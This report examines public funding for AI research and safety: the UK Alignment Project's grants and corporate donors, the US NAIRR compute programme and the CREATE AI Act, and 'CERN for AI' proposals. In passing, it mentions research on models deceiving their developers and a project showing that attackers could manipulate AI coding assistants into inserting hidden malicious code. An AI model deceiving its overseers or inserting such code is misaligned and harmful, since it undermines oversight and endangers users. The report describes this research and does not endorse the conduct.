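Most of AISI's work is testing, but its Alignment Project is the clearest case of a government funding alignment research specifically. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the project on 30 July 2025, with over £15 million for grants of up to £1 million each. By February 2026, the fund had passed £27 million and AISI had announced the first 60 funded projects, in eight countries.

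These sums are small for a government but large for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of this research, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. The UK project's original £15 million was worth about $20 million. Transformer also notes that ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, was already spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI. Few voters are likely to have heard of that programme either.

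The project funds work on two questions. One is how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to. The other is how to build systems that don't try. Three of the grants show how widely AISI has interpreted them:

- LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
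- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, including what a system should remember and what it should forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. With today's optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, which could make the result easier to predict and steer.

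The Stanford project will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, every AI company will want it, which shows why critics call some alignment grants a subsidy. But a method that only made training more predictable would also be worth public money.

British taxpayers are helping to pay professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford for research that American companies can use. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce a danger that Britain shares, because the best researcher for a problem may well work abroad, but a newspaper could easily attack it. Canada and Australia have reduced the unfairness a little by contributing to the fund through their own AI safety institutes. Their contributions also slightly ease the problem of every government waiting for others to pay.

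Ministers justified the project in much the same way as AISI did. Kyle said in 2025 that the project would help AI deliver growth, better public services and skilled jobs. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackles it "head-on". He treated public distrust as a problem for the industry that research could solve. This argument would do little to reassure someone who distrusts the companies' motives rather than their technology.

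### How AISI chose the projects

Interest was enormous. AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The selection had two stages:

1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest. AISI judged each one on its relevance, feasibility, innovation and usefulness in practice, and on the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101.
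2. Each shortlisted team worked with a member of AISI's staff to improve its plan and budget, then sent a full proposal. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed these and chose 60.

About one applicant in 13 succeeded, but shortlisted teams had a better than even chance, so most of the selection happened at the first stage. Under the timetable in the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, applications closed on 10 September 2025 and AISI was to announce the shortlist a week later. If AISI kept to that schedule, it sorted more than 100 applications a day. At the average grant of about £450,000, doubling the budget would still have left more than 600 applicants unfunded. Many of their proposals were probably weak, but AISI could clearly have spent more without running out of people to fund.

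Britain also has smaller schemes. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund offers between £50,000 and £200,000 a project, and an earlier programme on risks to systems such as finance and energy supported 20 projects. DSIT (2025) said the Challenge Fund would prioritise work "that would not be realised without this support". This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because applicants have an incentive to say that nobody else will fund them.

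### The missing second round

In February 2026 the British government promised to open a second round of Alignment Project grants that summer, and the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect it. The round didn't open, and by August AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

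AISI didn't give a reason. The abolition of its department in July may have been enough to delay a grant scheme, and staff with 60 new projects to supervise may not have wanted more. But a general lack of money is a poor explanation, because in October the Treasury announced £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on standards. Some of that may go to alignment grants, but ministers didn't promise it.

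The contrast fits the American evidence, in which people ask for independent tests much more often than for research on making models behave well. When politicians became more worried about AI, they gave more money to the body that tests it, while that body's best-known alignment fund stayed closed. Researchers presumably noticed this too, and a university can't hire a team for a field whose main public fund may not reopen next year.

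### What the companies contributed

The AI Security Institute lists 16 backers besides the advisory board, including governments, charities, investors and four large technology companies. The companies have also offered to support the October Budget's new biosecurity laboratory, which will use AI to detect biological threats.

| Company | Contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Funding for the Alignment Project | £5.6 million |
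| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing credits for the Alignment Project | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | Computing resources for the Alignment Project, according to Transformer | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Support for the Alignment Project | Not stated |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Credits to use their models at the biosecurity laboratory | Up to £200 million |

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million fund and nearly half of the £12 million added in February. If the £27 million includes Amazon's credits, the two companies together account for up to 39% of the fund. If the credits are additional, the total is £32 million and their share is up to 33%. Counting Anthropic and Microsoft would raise either figure.

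The government's two press releases don't state how much of the fund came from British taxpayers, a strange omission for a project that ministers present as a British achievement. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the companies added to public money or replaced it.

Credits are also worth less than cash. A company that gives £5 million of computing at list price spends less than that to provide it, and nothing on credits that researchers don't use. At the biosecurity laboratory, the credits could be worth twice the £100 million of public money. Scientists there will build their tools around the donors' models, and may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out.

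### Should a public fund take the companies' money?

At the average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 more projects. Supporters of company money can also argue that a voluntary gift now is better than a levy that may never pass, and that computing credits let university researchers run experiments they couldn't otherwise afford. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said, reasonably, that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

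How many extra projects OpenAI's £5.6 million gift paid for depends on what the government would have spent without it. If ministers had planned to spend £27 million anyway, the gift saved the Treasury that £5.6 million and paid for no additional research. The timing suggests it did pay for more, because the fund started at £15 million and grew when new donors joined.

The main worry is that donors will steer the research. A company might prefer research on making models follow instructions, which it can sell, over research on proving that a model has deceived its developers. Even if the company vetoes nothing, staff who hope for another gift may avoid topics that would annoy it.

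There is little sign that OpenAI steered the first round. The government announced OpenAI's gift five months after applications closed and after AISI had chosen the winners. OpenAI may have been discussing the gift for some time, but the project had published its research questions the previous July. Anthropic and Amazon, however, backed the fund from its first day.

The published rules offer some protection from donor influence by having expert reviewers and a moderation board, rather than donors, assess proposals against public criteria. With so many backers, no single one can close the fund by leaving. But AISI doesn't say in its account of the selection whether donors took part, and they appear to have some influence. Commercial applicants must accept additional terms "according to the requirements of our coalition of funding partners", and the partners may consider paying for projects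 above the normal £1 million limit.

The advisory board is another possible route for industry influence. AISI says that its advisers "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project. One of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, is also on OpenAI's board, as Transformer notes, and another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Both know the subject well, and a board without anyone from industry would miss a lot. Conflicts of interest can also arise outside companies. Yoshua Bengio advises the project, and LawZero, which he founded, received one of its grants. He may have had nothing to do with that decision, since other people reviewed the proposals. AISI could remove the doubt by publishing who recused themselves from which decisions.

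Named critics have so far focused on other problems. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the research but warned against being "overly dependent on foreign-owned tech giants", according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). He was talking mainly about who owns the computers and data. His company competes with Amazon and Microsoft, so he would gain if the government bought from British companies.

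Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, made a more serious complaint about AISI itself when she told Parliament that its analysis of models before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images", according to Westminster Brief. AISI was never meant to police images and can't forbid a release, which is roughly her point. A voter who hears that Britain has a well-funded institute for AI security will expect it to stop things like this. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. AISI already has a reason not to offend companies, because it depends on their goodwill to see their models early, and accepting their money for grants gives it another.

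It is unclear whether the gifts damage public trust. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, yet the government named OpenAI and Microsoft in the headline of its February press release, as if the names would reassure people. They may reassure other donors and investors more than voters. The survey experiment described earlier could easily test the effect on trust by telling some people that a university's research money came partly from OpenAI.

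Ministers could reduce both risks without spending much by publishing how much each donor gives, barring donors from the selection, and guaranteeing researchers the right to publish whatever they find. They could also ask companies to commit several years of money in advance, so that companies couldn't withdraw the second year's funding over an embarrassing result in the first. If a company refused these terms, the public would learn something about its motives for giving.

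### Do more worried countries spend more?

Countries other than Britain and the United States have similar bodies. The last column shows the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025.

| | Budget of the institute or office | Source of the money | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | About £66 million a year, before the new £120 million | General taxation, with gifts towards the alignment grants | 39% |
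| **United States** | $10 million a year | Yearly appropriations | 50% |
| **Canada** | C$50 million over five years | Federal budget | 45% |
| **Australia** | A$29.9 million to set up its institute | Federal budget | 49% |
| **Japan** | Part of the budget of a government IT agency | National budget | 28% |
| **EU AI Office** | €46.5 million to start with | Existing EU programmes | 29% in Germany, 50% in Italy |

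(Apart from the British and American figures, these are the sums that governments announced at the start, and later additions could change them.)

Countries whose people are more worried about AI don't spend more on AI safety. Britain spends about 95 pence per person a year on AISI, the most of the four countries compared here, although its public is the least worried. Americans are the most worried, but the United States spends only about three cents per person on CAISI. Canada's C$10 million a year comes to about 24 Canadian cents per person, and Australia spends about 27 Australian cents per person a year if its money has to last four years.

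This pattern doesn't show that worry reduces spending. Four countries would fall into it about one time in 12 even if public concern had no effect, ignoring the order of Canada and Australia, which are nearly level. Britain also accounts for most of the difference, and its large budget comes from one prime minister's decision in 2023, two years before Pew asked its question.

The bodies also do different jobs. The EU AI Office enforces a law, so much of its money pays for regulators rather than scientists. CAISI's $10 million excludes whatever the NSA spends on testing AI, and Britain's £66 million excludes ARIA's programme. Pew asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, not about AI companies, and people in Canada or Australia may dislike the companies more than they fear the technology, or the reverse. Spending could also affect worry. A visible and competent institute might reassure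 the public, in which case AISI's budget would partly explain the low concern in Britain.

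## Public computing power for researchers in the United States

Companies pay for a large part of Britain's alignment fund. They may also supply most of the computing in NAIRR, the American programme that gives researchers computing power, data and models. NAIRR is therefore among the easiest public spending on AI research to attack as a favour to the industry. If hostility to AI companies hurts public spending on AI research, the damage should be visible in NAIRR.

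### What researchers get and who supplies it

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science outside medicine, leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) with 13 other agencies. Researchers apply through an online portal, and successful applicants receive resources rather than cash. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the resources available as time on GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), datasets, and credits to use AI models, from both federal and commercial suppliers. For example, a University of Michigan team used computing from Nvidia and Microsoft and models from OpenAI to look for better energy-storage materials, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The programme has served about 900 research teams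 and educators since it began as a pilot in January 2024.

NSF lists what each outside partner promised the pilot and puts a dollar value on seven of the contributions. These seven total about $57 million, and Nvidia and Microsoft account for 87% of that. Nvidia promised $30 million, including $24 million of computing, and Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. OpenAI offered up to $1.25 million in access to its models. Other contributions have no stated value. Amazon offered credits for at least 20 projects, and Anthropic gave ten climate researchers access to Claude. NSF later announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, would give a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

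At the launch, officials expected tens of millions of dollars from federal agencies and a similar amount from the private sector, according to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*. That suggests companies and other private donors supplied about half of the pilot's value. Their share of the computing was probably larger. CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, estimated that the six publicly funded computer systems in the early pilot were together as powerful as about 5,000 H100s. But those systems were also busy with other science, and NAIRR projects only got slices of their time, worth about 3.2 × 10²⁴ calculations in total. In CSET's conversion an H100 does about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so the slices came to

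3.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 1.2 million H100 hours

The $44 million of computing from Nvidia and Microsoft would amount to 4.4 million H100 hours even at the high price of $10 an hour. This comparison is rough because CSET looked only at the first few months and left out some hours that NSF hadn't yet assigned to a machine, and researchers may not have used all the credits that companies promised. Still, the gap is wide enough that companies probably supplied most of the pilot's computing at first.

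The public share also depended heavily on one supercomputer, Summit, which made up 87.5% of the public capacity that CSET counted and was due to close in October 2024.

### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $35 million centre

NAIRR began with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required NSF to set up a task force to design it. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would go to new computing, data and software, at $750 million every two years. An organisation to run the programme would cost $55–65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million a year.

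Congress didn't provide the money for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot within 90 days, and NSF launched it with contributions from 11 agencies and 25 private partners, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. President Trump revoked Biden's order but kept the pilot, and his AI Action Plan called for a "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability".

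*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

| | Task force plan, 2023 | Operations centre, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Total** | $2.6 billion over six years | $35 million over five years |
| **Average per year** | $433 million | $7 million |
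| **Coordination and support, per year** | $55–65 million | $7 million |
| **Computing, data and software, per year** | $375 million | Nothing |

The yearly totals differ by a factor of about 60, but that exaggerates the retreat, because most of the plan's money was for computers and the centre's award doesn't pay for any. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) says that the centre will "NOT be funded to acquire or operate the physical hardware" that researchers use. It will run the portal, coordinate the suppliers and train users. The fair comparison is with the plan's budget for the same kind of work, which was eight or nine times as large. (Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* gave $35 million as the yearly figure, which would have made the gap look much smaller.)

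NSF is also offering $100 million for up to ten state and regional computing hubs, on similar terms. NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff and training, while states, universities, donors and companies provide the computers. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell have said they intend to help. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the partners could reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone.

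NSF could not have paid for the original plan itself. The NSF office that houses NAIRR awarded $249 million across all its programmes in fiscal 2025, according to workshop slides from NSF (2026), so $375 million a year for NAIRR's resources would have needed a large new appropriation. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that in July Kratsios promised $5 billion for AI in science from several agencies' budgets, even though overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. But that money is for using AI to make discoveries, not for finding out whether AI is safe.

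### Why a popular bill keeps failing

The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR permanent in law. The House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024 (Axios (2024)), but it didn't become law, and its sponsors had to start again in 2025. The committee approved the new version by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026, according to its record. Senators from both parties introduced their own bill on 29 April, but the American Institute of Physics's tracker, *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI)* (2026), lists no action on it since.

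Public anger at AI companies is a poor explanation for these failures. If members had thought the bill looked like a handout to Big Tech, some would probably have voted against it or tried to bar the largest companies from receiving money. Apart from a general rewrite by Jay Obernolte, the only amendment on the committee's record concerned making NAIRR's resources work together. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for large technology companies, publicly supported the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026).

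A better explanation is that hardly anyone loses much when the bill fails. NSF went ahead with the operations centre without the bill and told FedScoop that the money would come from its normal appropriations (FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*). Universities already have the pilot, and companies can already give it credits. Biden administration officials argued that a law was important because a full NAIRR would need a lot of money, but the bill no longer offers any.

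The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), which the committee adopted, doesn't specify an amount of funding. NSF would set up NAIRR only if its director decides that the pilot succeeded. The bill relies on contributions from agencies, states and private partners, and lets NSF charge researchers who need more than a free basic allowance. These terms make the bill easy to support, which may be why the vote was unanimous. But they also give universities little reason to lobby for it, especially while fighting cuts to their grants.

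House leaders also have limited time for separate bills, and the CREATE AI Act competes with nine others that the same committee approved in June. The only NAIRR measure to become law, the 2020 act, was part of the yearly defence bill, which Congress always passes. Attaching the CREATE AI Act to a similar bill would probably help it more than another unanimous committee vote. If that doesn't happen before January, the bill will lapse again.

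### Does NAIRR weaken the companies or help them?

Supporters present NAIRR as a way to loosen the companies' hold on AI research. Announcing the June vote, MacKenzie, in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, wrote that only a handful of major technology companies can now afford the necessary tools. Some supporters have appealed directly to dislike of those companies. While the task force was at work, an opinion piece for a national research cloud ran under the headline The Hill's *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*

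Some of the companies' harshest critics opposed the programme for the same reason. In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study technology's effects on society, asked the task force to recommend against it. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. Modern AI research needs huge amounts of computing and data, which a few companies control.
2. The government can't soon build anything comparable. Even if it bought the machines, the companies would still own the software and tools that define how researchers work.
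3. So the government would have to license the infrastructure from those companies.
4. Public money would then make the companies richer, and academics and officials would depend on them more, which would make the companies harder to regulate.

The institutes had some evidence for the third step. They quoted John Etchemendy of Stanford, a leading advocate of the research cloud, who said it would be "a huge mistake" to build a supercomputer centre because it would soon be obsolete. They also pointed out that a former Google chief executive chaired a national commission that backed the cloud, and that its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Meredith Whittaker, a founder of AI Now, called NAIRR "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. The critics wanted the money to go to neglected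 fields of research, scholarships and audits of corporate AI systems. AI Now's Sarah Myers West was still sceptical after the pilot began, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

So far the money hasn't gone where Whittaker predicted. In the pilot, the largest contributions went from Nvidia and Microsoft to researchers. The operations centre's $35 million goes to two public universities. Some public money reaches cloud companies, for instance through CloudBank, which NSF funds so that researchers can use commercial clouds. But the large subsidy would have come from the $2.25 billion for resources in the 2023 plan, which Congress never funded.

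The critics' concern about dependence was better founded. When companies donate computing, they can decide how much to give, which research it supports and when to stop. A scientist who relies on OpenAI's credits to test OpenAI's models has a reason to be careful about what she publishes. A government that bought the same computing would at least have a contract. By spending very little, Congress avoided subsidizing the companies but left researchers more dependent on their donations. More public money could reduce that dependence, but much of it would go to the companies the critics want to weaken.

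Supporters of NAIRR exaggerate too. The pilot's public machines had about 1.4% of the computing power of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024, or about 0.2% without Summit. CSET found that all the computing time the pilot had allocated could have trained a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4, and no single project could have all of it. Newer public machines are more powerful, but the companies' computing power has grown much faster. NAIRR can't end the companies' lead in building AI, but it can help outside researchers study it, because many useful experiments need only a few dozen chips and a model whose inner workings researchers are free to examine.

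Depending on the government is also a risk. Brandi Geurkink, who runs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that public computing needs safeguards against political interference. Her worry is reasonable, because NSF has cancelled many grants since April 2025 that officials thought too concerned with diversity. Government Executive reports that some of the cancelled work was on detecting deepfakes. According to Kovac, the administration has also proposed letting political appointees choose which research gets federal money. A researcher whose results could embarrass both AI companies and the White House might be safer with computing power from several sources.

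### How much of it goes to safety research

CSET says the pilot was originally meant "particularly" for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and one of NSF's four goals for NAIRR is still to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust". (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.) The CREATE AI Act now gives NAIRR three purposes: research, skills and research capacity. It mentions safety only in connection with training new users and reviewing the resources.

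NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects, two of which are relevant to AI safety. One, at Northeastern University, lets outside researchers examine the internal calculations of large language models, which is useful for alignment research. The other, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. The remaining three are about crop pests, cancer treatment and whether AI can untie knots. These examples suggest that safety gets a minority of the computing, but NSF chose them to impress readers, so two out of five is not a reliable estimate.

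The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated from a random sample of NSF's computer science grants from 2018 to 2022 that 10–15% of the AI money went to "trustworthy AI". If the same share applied to NAIRR's 900 teams, about 90 to 135 of them would be doing such work. The share could be higher now, because interest in AI safety has grown a lot since 2022. But trustworthy AI also includes privacy and fairness, so safety science would account for only part of it.

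Companies reserved little of what they gave for safety research. OpenAI set aside up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society, which is less than 2% of the $57 million in contributions with a stated value. IBM added some datasets for testing safety but didn't state their value.

If about 10% of NAIRR's computing goes to safety science, an extra $100 million for NAIRR would buy roughly $10 million of computing for safety science, as much as CAISI's yearly budget. An advocate who cares mainly about safety would do much better to ask for a reserved share of NAIRR's computing than for a bigger NAIRR. A reserved share would also be easier to defend to voters who dislike AI companies, since it would go to people who look for faults in the companies' products.

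### California and New York

California attached its public computing project to a law that regulates AI companies. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027. CalCompute was also part of SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

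The rules in SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the section on CalCompute applies only if the legislature appropriates money for it. Distrust of AI companies may have helped pass the law, including its CalCompute section. The companies pay most of the cost of following the rules, while taxpayers would have to pay for the computers, so the part that needed less public money took effect first.

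In January 2024 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed Empire AI, a computing centre at the University at Buffalo that several of the state's universities would share. The plan included more than $400 million in funding, with up to $275 million from the state and the rest from the universities and private donors. The first machine was running by the end of that year. The state's share, which pays for the computers themselves, is nearly eight times the federal award for the NAIRR operations centre.

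Hochul's office complained that large technology companies controlled too much of the computing that AI needs, but she also promised jobs and a leading place for New York in AI, and she had donors ready to contribute. Empire AI looks more like the British AISI than like CAISI, in that a head of government wanted it and could put it in a budget. Because it is publicly owned, its researchers no longer have to rely on cloud credits, but they still need Nvidia's chips, so the critics' worry about dependence still applies in part.

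### Anger at data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A university supercomputer also uses electricity and water, so voters could come to oppose public computing too, even if they have nothing against university research.

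The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, planned a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township. By 2025 residents and the township's board were opposing the site. Some objected to the link with nuclear weapons, but many complaints were the usual ones about power, water and land. The township couldn't block the project through its zoning rules because the university is exempt from them. The exemption comes from the university's legal status in Michigan, not from public sympathy for academic computing, and it may make residents angrier.

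Most academic computing is much smaller than that. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would be as powerful as all of the early pilot's public machines combined and would need about 7 or 8 megawatts, including cooling. The largest commercial AI sites use hundreds of megawatts. Many universities can put a smaller cluster in an existing building without asking permission, and a local ban that applies only above a certain size might not affect these clusters.

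The greater risk to NAIRR is indirect. Credits from Microsoft and Nvidia depend on commercial data centres, and some public machines are housed in them too. Horizon, the Texas centre's new NSF supercomputer, is in a private company's data centre at Round Rock, near Austin. If local bans make data-centre space scarce, companies will probably keep what they have for paying customers and give less away. The task force's plan, in which the government pays for its own resources, would have protected researchers from a cut in donated computing, but not from a general rise in prices.

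Legislators could also use the anger to help researchers. A state or town could approve a data centre on the condition that the owner reserves 1% of its computing power for public universities. Residents worried about their bills would probably prefer cheaper electricity, so this condition is more likely to work alongside a deal to lower bills than in place of one.

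## Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Researchers who use NAIRR depend heavily on computing that companies donate. Governments could avoid this dependence by building one large laboratory together, which supporters call a "CERN for AI". But people use that name for three different plans: a laboratory that does only safety research, a European competitor to companies such as OpenAI and Google, and an international body with a monopoly on building the most advanced AI.

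### How CERN works

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 25 countries pay for together, because its accelerators would be too expensive for most of them to build alone. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member's contribution depends on its average national income over the latest three years with figures. Apart from some caps and special cases,

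country's payment = total contributions × (country's national income ÷ all members' national income)

CERN says its members will pay 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026. Germany's share is 20.4%, Britain's is 15.1% and Estonia's is less than 0.2%. Each country has one vote on the governing council, although Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia.

The AI proposals copy CERN's pooled funding, shared machines and, to varying degrees, open results. CERN has to publish its findings or otherwise make them generally available, and it can't do military work.

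Governments can evidently spend a lot on research that few voters follow. Britain's contribution to CERN is 186 million Swiss francs this year, well over twice the £66 million a year that AISI has reported. This funding is also fairly safe from shifts in domestic opinion, because a minister who wanted to cut it would have to persuade other member countries or withdraw Britain from CERN.

The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was the first to call for a CERN for AI, in 2017, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). He wanted a collaboration as large as CERN, with scientists from many disciplines, money for ambitious basic research, and results that the whole world could use. Matching CERN's present size would cost about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year.

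### A laboratory for safety research

The clearest plan for a safety laboratory is the "AI Safety Project" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would bring leading experts together and give them engineers and a lot of computing power to study how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. Unlike CERN, the laboratory wouldn't have to belong to governments, but it should draw on experts from companies and civil society either way.

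The plan has no published price comparable with the others, but CAISI's costs allow a rough guess. IFP's costings imply about $454,000 per person a year, so 1,000 staff would cost about $454 million a year. Large experiments would add to that, though the total could still be smaller than CERN's budget.

A joint laboratory would make each government less tempted to wait for others to pay. It should also appeal to voters who distrust AI companies. But its researchers would get those companies' models through agreements, and a company could refuse to sign or hand over a model too late for the results to matter.

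### A European rival to American companies

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It came out in January 2025, a week after OpenAI and its partners announced the $100 billion Stargate project.

The proposed laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, of which about €25 billion would go to data centres. The EU, national governments and private partners would provide most of this up front, and the laboratory could raise more by licensing its models and renting out spare computing power. It would need new money before long, because AI chips last about four years, whereas a particle accelerator can last for decades.

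Britain, Switzerland and Canada would join the European countries as founding members of the laboratory. Representatives of the member countries would sit on its board and make the major decisions, with votes weighted partly by how much each country has invested. Companies could advise but not vote. Managers would run the daily work independently. Two boards of independent experts would advise the governments, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on when to scale up or release a model.

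Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to make AI that people can trust, and they would reserve at least 25% of its computing and staff budget for what they call foundational research, including interpretability, systems with mathematical limits on what they can do, and more reliable reasoning. But they also say the laboratory must strengthen Europe's economy and security "from day one", and they want it to eventually be able to build some of the most advanced AI in the world.

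The quarter of the €30–35 billion reserved for foundational research would be €7.5–8.8 billion, or at least €2.5 billion a year. That is about 20 times what AISI will get if it spreads its new money over three years. Some of the research would be on problems such as invented facts, which companies already have a commercial reason to solve. But if only a fifth of it were safety science that companies neglect, the laboratory would still spend about four times as much on that as AISI spends in total. An enormous industrial project could therefore fund a lot of safety research alongside its main work, as long as nobody diverted the reserved quarter to other uses.

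### A laboratory with a monopoly

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, described the most drastic version in the Financial Times in April 2023. Under his "island" proposal, scientists would build the most powerful AI in a highly secure site cut off from outside networks. Every other attempt to build such systems would be illegal, and companies could sell the results only once they were provably safe. Two months later, the British government made Hogarth chair of the taskforce that became AISI.

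Hogarth sketched the idea without setting out a budget or rules for governing the project. Its cost would be hard to estimate. With no competitors, the island wouldn't have to match what the companies spend, but governments would have to enforce the ban worldwide, and people would have to do without any products it delayed.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that safety and security may be easier to ensure if much of the most advanced work is done in one international institution rather than in many separate laboratories. A government inspector would have one site to watch instead of a dozen. But if its researchers made a serious mistake, no rival laboratory would have the skill to notice it. The institution would also give whoever controlled it extraordinary power, so countries would have to agree on how to govern it before they agreed to stop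 their own companies from doing the same work.

### What Europe has paid for

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had already called for a CERN for AI when the blueprint appeared. The Commission has since funded two smaller projects, a network of researchers and a set of computing centres, instead of a single laboratory.

The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is a network that EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* describes as a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI.'" It began in November 2025 with €107 million for a pilot meant to help with health, environmental research and predicting disasters, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025). In June 2026 it was still a pilot and was recruiting academics for an advisory board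 (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven of the computing centres, called AI gigafactories, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the advertised price is about €30 billion, of which private investors would provide €20 billion and governments €10 billion.

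Most of the public money for the EU's AI gigafactories hasn't been committed yet. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed €1 billion, which member states must at least match, and another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Governments promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, but don't pay for its construction. These promises make it easier for the owners to raise money. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. If that infrastructure cost €4 billion, the EU could promise up to €680 million per site, so its €1 billion would cover the maximum share for only about one and a half sites.

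| | Money committed | Position in early December 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI factories** (smaller centres attached to supercomputers) | €2.6 billion | 19 in 16 countries | Computing for start-ups and researchers |
| **AI gigafactories** | €1 billion from the EU, and at least as much from member states | Bidding closed for one group of sites and open for the other | Computing to train and run advanced models in Europe |
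| **RAISE** | €107 million for the pilot | Pilot phase | Using AI in science, and basic research on AI |

(The figures for AI factories come from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers and the gigafactory tender.)

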